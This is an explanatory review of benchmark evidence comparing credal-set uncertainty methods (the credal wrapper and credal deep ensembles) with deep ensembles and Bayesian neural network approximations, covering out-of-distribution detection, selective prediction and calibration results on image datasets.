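# Credal Methods Compared with Deep Ensembles and Bayesian Approximations: The Benchmark Evidence

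## What is being compared and how it is scored

Credal methods make a machine-learning classifier output a set of probability distributions instead of one. Their main competitors, deep ensembles and approximate Bayesian neural networks, produce a collection of distributions and average them. Both families are meant to flag inputs about which a classifier has learned too little. Since about 2024, researchers have published a series of experiments comparing the two families, nearly all of them on images.

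### One distribution, two kinds of uncertainty

A neural network that classifies photographs as cats, dogs or foxes converts its internal scores into three probabilities that sum to one. Suppose it gives 0.49 to cat, 0.49 to dog and 0.02 to fox. The photograph could be ambiguous, such as one of a distant animal in fog, or the training data could have included too few similar animals, and the probabilities don't distinguish between these two causes.

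Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities. A person who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen heads half the time knows the chance of heads very well but still cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities. A person who picks up a bent coin for the first time can also do no better than fifty-fifty, but a few hundred tosses would remove most of their ignorance about its chance of heads.

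A single predicted distribution can express only aleatoric uncertainty. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) explains that the probabilities from one trained network don't indicate how far they may be from the true probabilities. Representing this epistemic uncertainty requires either a distribution over distributions or a set of distributions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either depending on the class of model and the features it receives.

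### How ensembles and Bayesian networks produce a collection

A deep ensemble is the simplest of these methods. Engineers train the same network several times from different random starting weights, run each input through every copy and average the outputs. Five copies are common, but *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package and a large benchmark study, used ten. Many researchers interpret the result as a rough form of Bayesian averaging, although nothing in the training is Bayesian.

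A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a distribution over the network's weights before any data arrive, and the goal is to find the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for networks of realistic size, so every practical version approximates it. Variational inference uses a simple family of distributions, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and training adjusts the Gaussians to match the posterior as closely as possible. Each weight then has a mean and a spread, which doubles the number of parameters. To make a prediction, the program repeatedly draws a full set of weights from the Gaussians and computes a distribution over the classes from each set.

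Dropout switches off random units of a network during training to keep them from depending too closely on one another. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout gets its samples by leaving dropout on after training, so each pass through the network uses a different random part of it and gives a slightly different distribution. Hofman and colleagues ran 100 passes per input with half the activations off, while Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, ran ten.

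The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It fits a Gaussian around the final weights and sets its width from the curvature of the training loss. If the loss hardly changes as a weight moves, the data constrain that weight only weakly and the Gaussian is wide. Most practical versions do this only for the last layer. One can then sample weights from the Gaussian, as in variational inference, or use a closed-form approximation to the averaged prediction. The closed-form approach does not produce a collection unless one is sampled separately.

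Each of these methods produces a list of equally weighted distributions. Their average determines the predicted class, and their spread represents the epistemic uncertainty.

### How credal methods produce a set

Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, proposed the least costly credal method, the credal wrapper. It takes the distributions that an ensemble or a Bayesian network has already produced and notes, for each class, the smallest and the largest probability that any member gives. These two numbers form the class's probability interval. The credal set then contains every distribution whose probabilities all fall inside their intervals. The paper illustrates the idea with three weather forecasts, which can stand for three members of an ensemble:

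| | Rainy | Sunny | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Member 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Probability interval | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

The average row would look almost the same if all three members had given every class a probability of one third. The members' disagreement is still present in the list of individual predictions, and the intervals show it directly.

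The intervals do not show how many members make each forecast. If seven more members repeat the second forecast, the average moves to 0.17, 0.23 and 0.60, but the intervals stay the same. Advocates of credal sets consider this an advantage. Löhr and colleagues argue that using a distribution always requires an assumption beyond the distinction between plausible and implausible candidates. Wang and colleagues, in the credal-wrapper paper, worry that averaging hides the forecasts of a minority of members that happens to be right. The disadvantage is that a single badly trained member can widen an interval, and adding members can never shrink the set.

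To predict a class, the wrapper must convert the intervals back into a single distribution, called the intersection probability. It adds the same fraction of each interval's width to its lower bound, choosing the fraction so that the results sum to one. In the table, the lower bounds sum to 0.4 and the widths to 1.6, so the fraction is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. The resulting probabilities are 0.325, 0.2875 and 0.3875, and cloudy again has the highest.

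Credal ensembling also works on an ordinary ensemble, but its set is the convex hull of the members, which contains every weighted mix of their distributions. The method can first discard a chosen fraction of the members, starting with those farthest from the average, though Hofman and colleagues discarded none in their benchmark. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that the hull always lies inside the interval set and that the two are identical when there are only two classes. With three classes they can differ. For example, the distribution (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) satisfies all three intervals in the table, but no mix of the three forecasts produces it, because only the first forecast reaches 0.6 for sun and that forecast puts rain at 0.2.

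Both of these methods reuse networks that were not trained for credal sets, whereas credal deep ensembles change the training. *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that output a lower and an upper probability for each class. Their training loss simulates a gap between the training data and future data, so that wider intervals should reflect more epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble combines several such networks. CreDRO, from the 2026 paper on distributionally robust optimization, uses ordinary networks that each output one distribution, and varies how pessimistic their training is. In the version that *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reimplements, the first of ten members learns only from the half of each training batch with the largest losses. The share grows from member to member, and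 the last learns from the whole batch. The intervals come from the members' smallest and largest probabilities for each class, as in the wrapper.

The imprecise Bayesian network method, published as credal Bayesian deep learning, trains several Bayesian networks with different priors or likelihoods, averages the samples within each one and takes the convex hull of the averages. Hofman and colleagues used ten priors. For CIFAR10 (a standard set of small photographs), all ten were centred on zero, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3. They chose these values themselves because the original paper lists none and its public code repository is empty. Any benchmark score for this method therefore depends partly on the evaluators' guess at the priors.

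Credal relative likelihood decides which networks deserve a place in the set by how well they explain the training data. The likelihood of a network is the probability it assigns to the training labels, and its relative likelihood is that number divided by the likelihood of the best network:

$$\gamma(h) = \frac{L(h)}{L(h^{\mathrm{best}})}, \qquad \text{keep } h \text{ if } \gamma(h) \ge \alpha .$$

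Löhr and colleagues illustrate the threshold α with ten tosses of a fair coin. Six came up heads, so the best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6. A chance of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of about 0.82, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes the true value but a threshold of 0.8 includes it. Lowering α makes the set more likely to contain the truth but less informative.

Nobody can list every neural network above the threshold α, so Löhr and colleagues train a small ensemble and stop training each member when its relative likelihood reaches a target between α and 1. They start the members far apart by using a large constant in the final layer, which makes each member initially give nearly all its probability to one class, with a different class for each member if there are enough classes. The set therefore starts close to total ignorance and shrinks during training. Among later benchmarks, *Credal Machine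 Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* sets the threshold at 0.95 and Hofman and colleagues set it at 1, both citing the original results. At 1, every member has to match the best network, so the method differs little from a plain ensemble apart from its unusual initialization.

### Turning either object into one number

The standard tests all rank inputs from least to most uncertain, so an uncertainty measure must first reduce each set or collection to a single number. For collections, the usual choice is mutual information, which grows as the members' distributions move apart; label-wise variance and a Wasserstein distance are alternatives. For credal sets, most papers use the entropy difference; the alternatives are the generalized Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision. All six are meant to capture only epistemic uncertainty. Measures of total uncertainty, such as the entropy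 of the averaged prediction or the largest entropy within a credal set, also include aleatoric uncertainty.

A reported win for one method over another depends on both how each method represents uncertainty and the formula used to score it. The credal-wrapper experiments score the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty with mutual information and the credal set's with the entropy difference, so both the representation and the formula differ between the two methods.

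### The tests

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the most common test. A researcher trains a classifier on one dataset, shows it a mixture of new images from that dataset and images of another kind, and checks whether the second group gets higher uncertainty scores. The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.5. The unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

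AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. Researchers can therefore use it to compare measures that run on different scales. For the same reason, a user cannot work out from a high AUROC at what score to raise an alarm.

How hard the test is depends on the unfamiliar images. Far OOD data look nothing like the training set: house numbers shown to a network that knows animals and vehicles. Near OOD data resemble it closely, such as an animal species that was not among the training classes but has close relatives there. The datasets that recur in the comparisons are these:

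| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, CIFAR100 | Small colour photographs in 10 or 100 everyday classes | Training and familiar test data |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | Training and familiar test data |
| SVHN | House numbers from street photographs | Unfamiliar to CIFAR networks |
| Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST) | Small grey pictures of clothing | Unfamiliar to CIFAR networks |
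| Tiny-ImageNet | Reduced ImageNet photographs in 200 classes | Unfamiliar to CIFAR networks |
| SSB-hard, NINCO | Objects outside the ImageNet classes, many of them similar to those inside | Near OOD for ImageNet |
| iNaturalist, Textures | Plants and wildlife; surface patterns | Far OOD for ImageNet |
| ImageNet-O | Images outside the ImageNet classes, selected because they mislead classifiers | OOD for ImageNet |
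| CIFAR10-C, CIFAR100-C | CIFAR test images with added noise, blur and similar damage | Corrupted data |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from five Dutch medical centres | Shift between scanners |
| SeaShip, SeaShip-C, SeaShip-O | Ship photographs; damaged copies; ships from other collections | Familiar, corrupted and OOD data |

Selective prediction is closer to daily use. It measures how accurate a classifier is on the remaining cases when its most uncertain ones go to a human expert. The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the inputs kept against the share rejected. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right. Rejecting ten at random leaves accuracy at about 90%. If the ten most uncertain images include eight of the ten mistakes, rejecting them raises accuracy on the other 90 to about 98%. The area under the whole curve, the AUARC, summarizes it as a single number. This number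 reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty scores, since a classifier that makes fewer mistakes starts higher on the curve however good those scores are.

Studies also differ in which kind of uncertainty they use to reject inputs. Hofman and colleagues rank inputs by total uncertainty for rejection and by epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of sets and distributions, use epistemic uncertainty for both. The choice can matter because a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is a good candidate for rejection even if the network has learned all it can about digits.

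Corrupted test sets such as CIFAR10-C apply noise, blur and other damage to the ordinary test images at increasing levels of severity. The original labels still apply, so researchers can measure accuracy and the quality of the probabilities as the damage gets worse. They can't do this with house numbers shown to a CIFAR10 network, because none of the ten possible answers is right. Some papers also use the corrupted images for OOD detection. The credal-wrapper experiments, for example, pair CIFAR10 with CIFAR10-C, and a method scores well if it gives the damaged images more uncertainty than the clean ones.

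Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. If a classifier assigns 90% confidence to each of a hundred images and gets 80 right, that bin contributes a gap of ten points. Lower is better, though Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result depends somewhat on the number of bins. ECE needs one distribution per input, so a credal method must first collapse its set into a single distribution. The wrapper uses the intersection probability, credal ensembling uses the average of its members, and credal relative likelihood uses the prediction of its best network. ECE therefore evaluates the collapsed distribution, and the width of the set affects the score only to the extent that the collapsing rule uses it.

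All these tests are indirect, because no dataset supplies the true epistemic uncertainty. An image dataset may label a photograph "cat" or "ship", but it doesn't include how much epistemic uncertainty a given network should have about that photograph, which would depend on the network and its training data. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for relying on downstream tasks, though how well those tasks reflect epistemic uncertainty is disputed.

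The closest thing to a direct check uses images labelled by many people. CIFAR-10H, for example, provides human votes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the share of votes for each class approximates its true probability. Researchers can then measure coverage, which is how often a credal set contains the distribution of votes, and efficiency, which is how narrow the set is, computed as one minus the average interval width. The weather set above has an efficiency of 0.47. A set that contains every possible distribution has perfect coverage but zero efficiency, so neither figure means much without the other. The votes reveal only aleatoric uncertainty, so researchers must still infer whether the sets are wider where epistemic uncertainty is higher.

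### Three readings of the evidence

Researchers who have run or reviewed these tests disagree about what they show. The papers that introduce credal methods mostly report that these methods are better. Wang and colleagues claim that the credal wrapper gives better uncertainty estimates than both Bayesian networks and deep ensembles, and lower ECE on corrupted images. In a separate paper, Wang and colleagues claim that credal deep ensembles have higher test accuracy, lower ECE and much better estimates of epistemic uncertainty than standard deep ensembles.

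Others hold that ordinary ensembles are already good enough. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" because they beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and OOD detection in several independent benchmarks. They add that the advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. They consider credal deep ensembles promising, but note that the evidence comes from the work that proposed them and that there has been little independent testing so far.

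A third view is that neither approach is better in general, because the ranking depends on the uncertainty measure, the task and the baseline. In 2026, Wang and colleagues built both credal sets and distributions from the same predictions, using six model families, six measures and 14 benchmarks, and found that neither was consistently better. Hofman and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on ImageNet and also found credal and distribution-based methods among the top performers in both selective prediction and OOD detection.

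## The case that credal methods recognise unfamiliar inputs better

Proponents of credal methods rest most of their case on out-of-distribution detection. Epistemic uncertainty reflects gaps in what a classifier has learned, so a good estimate of it should be higher for kinds of image that were missing from the training data. By this reasoning, the method that better separates familiar from unfamiliar images should also estimate uncertainty better. Wang and colleagues make this argument for credal deep ensembles and call good detection scores "compelling evidence" of better uncertainty estimates. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument for the credal wrapper.

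In both sets of experiments, the main comparisons use ensembles of five networks and average each score over 15 runs. They measure uncertainty by mutual information for the ordinary ensemble and by the entropy difference for the credal method. The credal method's margins over ensembles on the CIFAR pairs shrink when both methods use total uncertainty instead.

The scores below are AUROCs in percent, so one point is 0.01. A margin counts as clear if it is larger than the sum of the two published spreads (the figures after ±). These spreads are probably a little too small. For credal deep ensembles, Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks of each kind and drew five at random for each run, so two runs share between one and two networks on average. If the AUROC behaved like a simple average over members, this overlap would make the spread about 18% too small.

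### Training a network to output intervals

An ordinary classification network outputs one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A network in a credal deep ensemble outputs two numbers per class, a midpoint and a half-width, which give each class a range of scores. Applying softmax separately to the lower and upper ends of these ranges does not work, because a class's "lower" probability can exceed its "upper" one. Wang and colleagues give the example of lower scores (−1, 0, 1) and upper scores (0, 1, 3). The first class gets a "lower" probability of 0.090 and an "upper" probability of 0.042, because its score rises by 1 while the third class's rises by 2.

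Interval softmax avoids the problem by varying one class's score at a time. It calculates the upper and lower probabilities of cat from cat's upper and lower scores, keeping every other class at its midpoint. Suppose cat's score has a midpoint of 2 and a half-width of 1, while dog and fox have midpoints of 0. The upper probability is e³/(e³ + 2), or 0.91, and the lower is e/(e + 2), or 0.58. Intervals built this way always contain at least one valid probability distribution.

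The function comes from an earlier design by the same group, credal-set interval neural networks (CreINNs). These build on interval neural networks, which output ranges instead of single numbers, and convert the ranges into probability intervals and then credal sets. Wang and colleagues describe CreINNs as effective on small datasets but needing too much computation to scale up. Credal deep ensembles change only the final layer, so a ResNet50 (a widely used 50-layer image network) for ImageNet grows from 25.6 to 27.6 million parameters and takes 5.7 milliseconds per image instead of 5.5. Training is slower, with one pass through CIFAR10 taking 74 seconds instead of 16, though Wang and colleagues expect better code to reduce the difference.

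The training loss borrows from distributionally robust optimization. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training images, which makes sense if future images come from the same distribution. Robust training allows for a different mix: it minimizes the average loss under the worst reweighting of the training images within some permitted range. Wang and colleagues use a simple approximation. For each batch of images, the program does the following:

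1. It computes two losses for every image, one from the upper probability of the correct class and one from the lower. Each loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability. For a cat with the interval above, the losses are 0.14 and 0.80.
2. It sorts the images by the second loss, from highest to lowest.
3. It keeps the worst share δ of them, which is half the batch by default.
4. It adds the average upper-probability loss over the whole batch to the average lower-probability loss over the images it kept, and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum.

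With η images in a batch, and $\overline{q}_n$ and $\underline{q}_n$ for the upper and lower probabilities of image n's correct class, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{n=1}^{\eta}\log_2 \overline{q}_n \;-\; \frac{1}{\lfloor\delta\eta\rfloor}\sum_{n\,\in\,\text{hardest}}\log_2 \underline{q}_n .$$

The first term reflects the assumption that future data will resemble the training data, so Wang and colleagues interpret the upper probability as an optimistic forecast. The second term concentrates on images that are hard for the network to classify, which may belong to groups that become more common in future data. They interpret the lower probability as a pessimistic forecast, and the gap between the two as ignorance about how much future data will differ from the training data.

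Both terms are smallest when the correct class has a probability of 1 at both ends of its interval, but the formula suggests why some width survives training. A slightly larger half-width reduces the first loss in proportion to $1-\overline{q}_n$ and increases the second in proportion to $1-\underline{q}_n$. The lower probability never exceeds the upper one, so for an image that counts equally in both terms, the increase is at least as large as the reduction, and training narrows the interval. Wang and colleagues observed this when δ was 1, with the bounds collapsing to single values. When δ is 0.5, half of each batch counts only in the first term, so widening the intervals for those images doesn't increase their loss. The intervals can grow until their lower probabilities put the images in the harder half, where the second term narrows the intervals again.

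The width of an interval depends on the chosen δ as well as on what the network has learned. On familiar CIFAR10 images, the average entropy difference was 0.356 bits at a δ of 0.5, 0.061 at 0.625 and 0.022 at 0.969. On unfamiliar SVHN images of house numbers, it was 1.609, 0.245 and 0.157 at the same values of δ. AUROC on SVHN stayed between 97.4 and 98.0 because the unfamiliar images still generally scored higher than the familiar ones. (At a δ of 0.5, AUROC was 97.44 in this experiment but 96.55 in the main results.) Users can therefore rely on the ranking without tuning δ carefully, but the size of the uncertainty score means little on its own.

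When Löhr and colleagues trained these networks on CIFAR10, the credal sets came close to single points and seldom contained the distribution of human votes. They attribute this weakness to a loss that draws the two bounds together. Wang and colleagues checked their own networks for the same problem and found that many sets for familiar CIFAR10 images were also close to single points, but the sets for unfamiliar images often were not. This difference helps the networks detect unfamiliar images, regardless of its effect on coverage.

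A credal deep ensemble combines five networks by averaging their lower probabilities and averaging their upper ones, so one unusual network has limited effect on the set's width. The wrapper instead takes the smallest and largest values. Wang and colleagues also tried that with the credal deep ensemble's networks, but the sets were too wide, and the detection scores fluctuated instead of improving steadily as they added networks.

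### Results for credal deep ensembles

The table gives the main results of Wang and colleagues. VGG16 is an older image network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network | Familiar / unfamiliar | Deep ensemble | Credal deep ensemble | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR10 / SVHN | 89.58 ± 0.93 | 96.55 ± 0.25 | 6.97 |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 86.87 ± 0.20 | 88.10 ± 0.26 | 1.23 |
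| ResNet50 | CIFAR100 / SVHN | 73.83 ± 1.97 | 78.55 ± 1.15 | 4.72 |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR100 / Tiny-ImageNet | 78.80 ± 0.20 | 82.54 ± 0.26 | 3.74 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet / ImageNet-O | 65.03 ± 0.53 | 67.82 ± 0.06 | 2.79 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR10 / SVHN | 82.19 ± 0.82 | 87.68 ± 0.73 | 5.49 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 78.58 ± 0.15 | 82.56 ± 0.28 | 3.98 |
| ViT | CIFAR10 / SVHN | 77.71 ± 1.67 | 88.57 ± 2.08 | 10.86 |
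| ViT | CIFAR10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 82.27 ± 0.79 | 88.73 ± 0.32 | 6.46 |

All nine margins are clear, even if the true spreads are a fifth larger than published. In the first row, a random house number scores lower than a random CIFAR10 image about 10% of the time with the ordinary ensemble and about 3% with the credal one. Wang and colleagues also report an advantage on the damaged images of CIFAR10-C.

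Credal deep ensembles were also better classifiers. They can choose either the class with the highest lower probability or the class with the highest upper probability, and the two rules give almost the same accuracy:

| | Deep ensemble | Highest lower probability | Highest upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 accuracy | 93.32% | 93.75% | 93.74% |
| CIFAR100 accuracy | 75.80% | 79.54% | 79.65% |
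| ImageNet accuracy | 77.92% | 78.41% | 78.51% |
| CIFAR10 ECE | 0.0131 | 0.0092 | 0.0108 |
| CIFAR100 ECE | 0.0392 | 0.0366 | 0.0268 |
| ImageNet ECE | 0.2415 | 0.5930 | 0.1685 |

The calibration claim needs a qualification. Wang and colleagues computed ECE from either the lower or the upper probability of the chosen class, depending on the rule. On ImageNet, the lower probability gives an ECE of 0.593. With an accuracy of 78%, this is consistent with an average lower probability of only about 0.19 for the chosen class. Wang and colleagues attribute the figure to the rule being conservative. The upper probability gives a smaller ECE than the ordinary ensemble on all three datasets, though an ECE of 0.17 is still large.

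Accuracy on CIFAR100 rose by almost four points, so some of the improvement in detection AUROC there may come simply from networks that have learned the classes better.

Training conditions were not always equal. The vision transformers have two of the largest margins in the table, but the ordinary ones trained for 25 epochs (passes through the data) and the credal ones for 40. On ImageNet, the ordinary members all started from a pretrained ResNet50 and trained for three more epochs at a learning rate of one millionth. Networks that start from the same point and change so little are unlikely to disagree much, and mutual information depends on disagreement. The credal members trained for five epochs at ten times that rate because, Wang and colleagues explain, their modified final layer needed the extra training. The VGG16 comparison is cleaner because both kinds of network trained for 20 epochs,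 and the credal margins are still 5.49 and 3.98 points.

ImageNet-O is the weakest part of the case for other reasons too. The area under the precision-recall curve, a second summary of detection, is almost the same for the ordinary ensemble (62.77) and the credal one (62.80). Replacing the entropy difference with the generalized Hartley measure reduces the credal AUROC from 67.82 to 63.46, below the ordinary ensemble's. Computing this measure involves every subset of the classes, so Wang and colleagues kept the nine most relevant classes and merged the other 991 into one. They attribute the drop to this coarse approximation. On the four CIFAR pairs, which needed less merging, the Hartley measure did slightly better than the entropy difference.

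Bayesian approximations appear only in a smaller experiment, because Wang and colleagues consider them hard to scale to large networks and datasets. They trained ResNet50s from scratch on CIFAR10 at its original size of 32 by 32 pixels, with ten passes per image for the Bayesian networks:

| Method | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Credal deep ensemble | 79.14 ± 1.49 | 82.85 ± 0.29 |
| Deep ensemble | 73.53 ± 1.65 | 76.13 ± 0.58 |
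| Variational inference, first version | 70.30 ± 3.55 | 72.91 ± 2.01 |
| Variational inference, second version | 70.15 ± 4.38 | 73.66 ± 1.46 |
| MC dropout, 10% of units off | 74.19 ± 1.55 | 75.04 ± 0.77 |
| MC dropout, 40% of units off | 61.66 ± 1.89 | 67.24 ± 1.36 |

The credal ensemble scores 5.61 and 6.72 points higher than the deep ensemble, and between 4.95 and 17.48 points higher than the Bayesian methods. But its SVHN score is 17 points lower than in the main experiment, which enlarged the same images to 224 by 224 pixels. How the networks were trained affected detection far more than whether the ensemble was credal or ordinary.

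A further experiment separates the effect of the robust loss from that of the intervals. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary networks, which give one probability per class, on only the hardest half of each batch. They used the same seeds and number of epochs as for the credal networks and scored ensembles of these ordinary networks by mutual information.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Plain ensemble | Ensemble with robust loss | Credal deep ensemble |
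|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 / SVHN | 89.58 | 87.21 | 96.55 |
| CIFAR10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 86.87 | 84.58 | 88.10 |
| CIFAR100 / SVHN | 73.83 | 74.38 | 78.55 |
| CIFAR100 / Tiny-ImageNet | 78.80 | 75.27 | 82.54 |

The robust loss alone made detection worse on three of the four pairs, and accuracy on CIFAR100 fell to 68.34%. So emphasizing hard images does not by itself explain the credal advantage. This control can't separate the effect of the intervals from that of the entropy difference, because the credal ensemble differs from it in both.

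### Scoring the same networks as a credal set

The credal wrapper allows a more controlled comparison because it does not change training, so any difference from the ordinary ensemble must come from how the networks' predictions are processed.

To choose a class, the wrapper uses the intersection probability, which adds a fraction of each interval's width to its lower bound. Wang and colleagues use the same fraction for every class because, they argue, there is no reason to trust one interval more than another. They also considered averaging the members' predictions, which always gives probabilities within the intervals but doesn't use the bounds, and taking the interval midpoints, which generally don't sum to one. A third option, rescaling the lower bounds to sum to one, can produce a distribution outside the credal set. For example, if two members predict (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4),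 the lower bounds are 0.6, 0 and 0. Rescaling them gives the first class a probability of 1, although both members predicted 0.6. The intersection probability is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

Using the intersection probability instead of the ordinary average makes little difference to class predictions. VGG16 ensembles on CIFAR10 reached 93.57% accuracy with the average and 93.47% with the intersection probability. With the intersection probability, their calibration got worse on clean images, where ECE rose from 0.015 to 0.033, but improved on corrupted ones.

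Detection relies on the entropies of the credal set. The next table compares ensembles of five networks before and after wrapping. EfficientNet-B2 is a compact image network, and ResNet18 is a smaller relative of ResNet50.

| Network | Familiar / unfamiliar | Plain | Wrapped | Margin | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR10 / SVHN | 89.74 ± 1.31 | 91.96 ± 1.33 | 2.22 | no |
| VGG16 | CIFAR10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 88.49 ± 0.17 | 89.80 ± 0.08 | 1.31 | yes |
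| ResNet18 | CIFAR10 / SVHN | 87.40 ± 0.68 | 88.63 ± 0.80 | 1.23 | no |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 87.94 ± 0.15 | 89.16 ± 0.15 | 1.22 | yes |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR10 / SVHN | 89.58 ± 0.93 | 93.77 ± 0.60 | 4.19 | yes |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 86.87 ± 0.20 | 88.78 ± 0.15 | 1.91 | yes |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR100 / SVHN | 73.83 ± 1.97 | 80.22 ± 1.96 | 6.39 | yes |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR100 / Tiny-ImageNet | 78.80 ± 0.20 | 81.00 ± 0.16 | 2.20 | yes |
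| ResNet50 | ImageNet / ImageNet-O | 65.70 ± 0.41 | 66.20 ± 0.38 | 0.50 | no |
| EfficientNet-B2 | CIFAR10 / SVHN | 95.76 ± 0.59 | 97.60 ± 0.25 | 1.84 | yes |
| EfficientNet-B2 | CIFAR10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 92.32 ± 0.14 | 93.55 ± 0.15 | 1.23 | yes |
| EfficientNet-B2 | CIFAR100 / SVHN | 87.52 ± 1.52 | 89.20 ± 1.19 | 1.68 | no |
| EfficientNet-B2 | CIFAR100 / Tiny-ImageNet | 85.29 ± 0.15 | 86.23 ± 0.10 | 0.94 | yes |
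| ViT | CIFAR10 / SVHN | 77.71 ± 1.67 | 80.71 ± 1.83 | 3.00 | no |
| ViT | CIFAR10 / Tiny-ImageNet | 82.27 ± 0.79 | 84.28 ± 0.76 | 2.01 | yes |
| ViT | CIFAR100 / SVHN | 81.41 ± 1.33 | 84.87 ± 1.06 | 3.46 | yes |
| ViT | CIFAR100 / Tiny-ImageNet | 81.18 ± 0.31 | 82.53 ± 0.32 | 1.35 | yes |

The wrapper scores higher in all 17 comparisons, and 12 of the margins are clear. Four of the other five involve SVHN, on which scores vary a lot from run to run. The test for a clear margin is also strict for this comparison. Both columns come from the same networks, so a good or bad training run moves both scores together, and even a small average gain could occur in every run. The spread of the gain itself would show whether it does, but Wang and colleagues report only the spread of each score. A plain EfficientNet-B2 ensemble beats a wrapped ResNet50 ensemble on all four CIFAR pairs, so switching to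 a better network, where possible, helps more than adding the wrapper.

On CIFAR100 and ImageNet, finding the largest and smallest entropy over every class takes a long time, so the program merges the less likely classes. This lowers the wrapper's score slightly, from 80.55 with all 100 classes to 80.22 with 20 on CIFAR100 against SVHN.

The gains over Bayesian networks are smaller. Wang and colleagues wrapped two versions of variational inference, which differ in how training estimates its gradients, and drew five samples from each. On VGG16 the wrapper added 1.20 and 0.87 points against SVHN and 0.93 and 0.72 against Tiny-ImageNet, but only the Tiny-ImageNet gains are clear. On ResNet18 all four gains were negligible, between 0.08 and 0.16 points. Five samples from one fitted Gaussian may differ too little to produce usefully wide intervals. Few users would run a network 1,000 times per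 image, but a test that drew 1,000 samples from one of the ResNet18 models fits this explanation. The wrapper scored 89.36 ± 1.25 against SVHN, compared with 87.24 ± 1.72 for mutual information, and 86.89 ± 0.19 against Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 83.94 ± 0.32.

For ensembles, Wang and colleagues make a practical argument: wrapping a few networks achieves more than training many. They drew ensembles of different sizes from a pool of 30 ResNet50s trained on CIFAR10:

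| Members | SVHN, plain | SVHN, wrapped | Tiny-ImageNet, plain | Tiny-ImageNet, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.64 | 91.97 | 86.31 | 87.57 |
| 5 | 89.26 | 93.50 | 86.83 | 88.65 |
| 10 | 90.54 | 95.03 | 87.75 | 89.62 |
| 25 | 91.31 | 95.84 | 88.46 | 90.22 |

Five wrapped networks beat 25 plain ones by about two points on SVHN and by 0.19 points on Tiny-ImageNet, where the difference is within the spread. On a CPU, an ensemble of five takes about 0.9 seconds per image, compared with about 4.5 seconds for an ensemble of 25. Computing the entropies adds about six milliseconds with ten classes. The wrapped score also keeps rising with more members. Since more members can only widen the intervals, the extra width evidently falls mostly on unfamiliar images.

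One overconfident member could also stretch a credal set until it contains almost every possible prediction. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing one member's prediction for each image with complete certainty about a single class. The wrapped ResNet50 ensembles scored 94.92 on SVHN, up from 93.77 without the change, and the plain ensembles also improved slightly. This is possibly because the members were already nearly certain about most familiar images, so the change mainly affected their predictions for unfamiliar ones. A member that is confidently wrong about familiar images would be a harder test.

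The wrapper and credal-deep-ensemble experiments evidently used the same baseline runs, so they aren't independent confirmations. Their plain ensembles have identical AUROCs and spreads for ResNet50 on all four CIFAR pairs and for ViT on both CIFAR10 pairs. If that baseline was unusually weak, both comparisons favoured the credal method.

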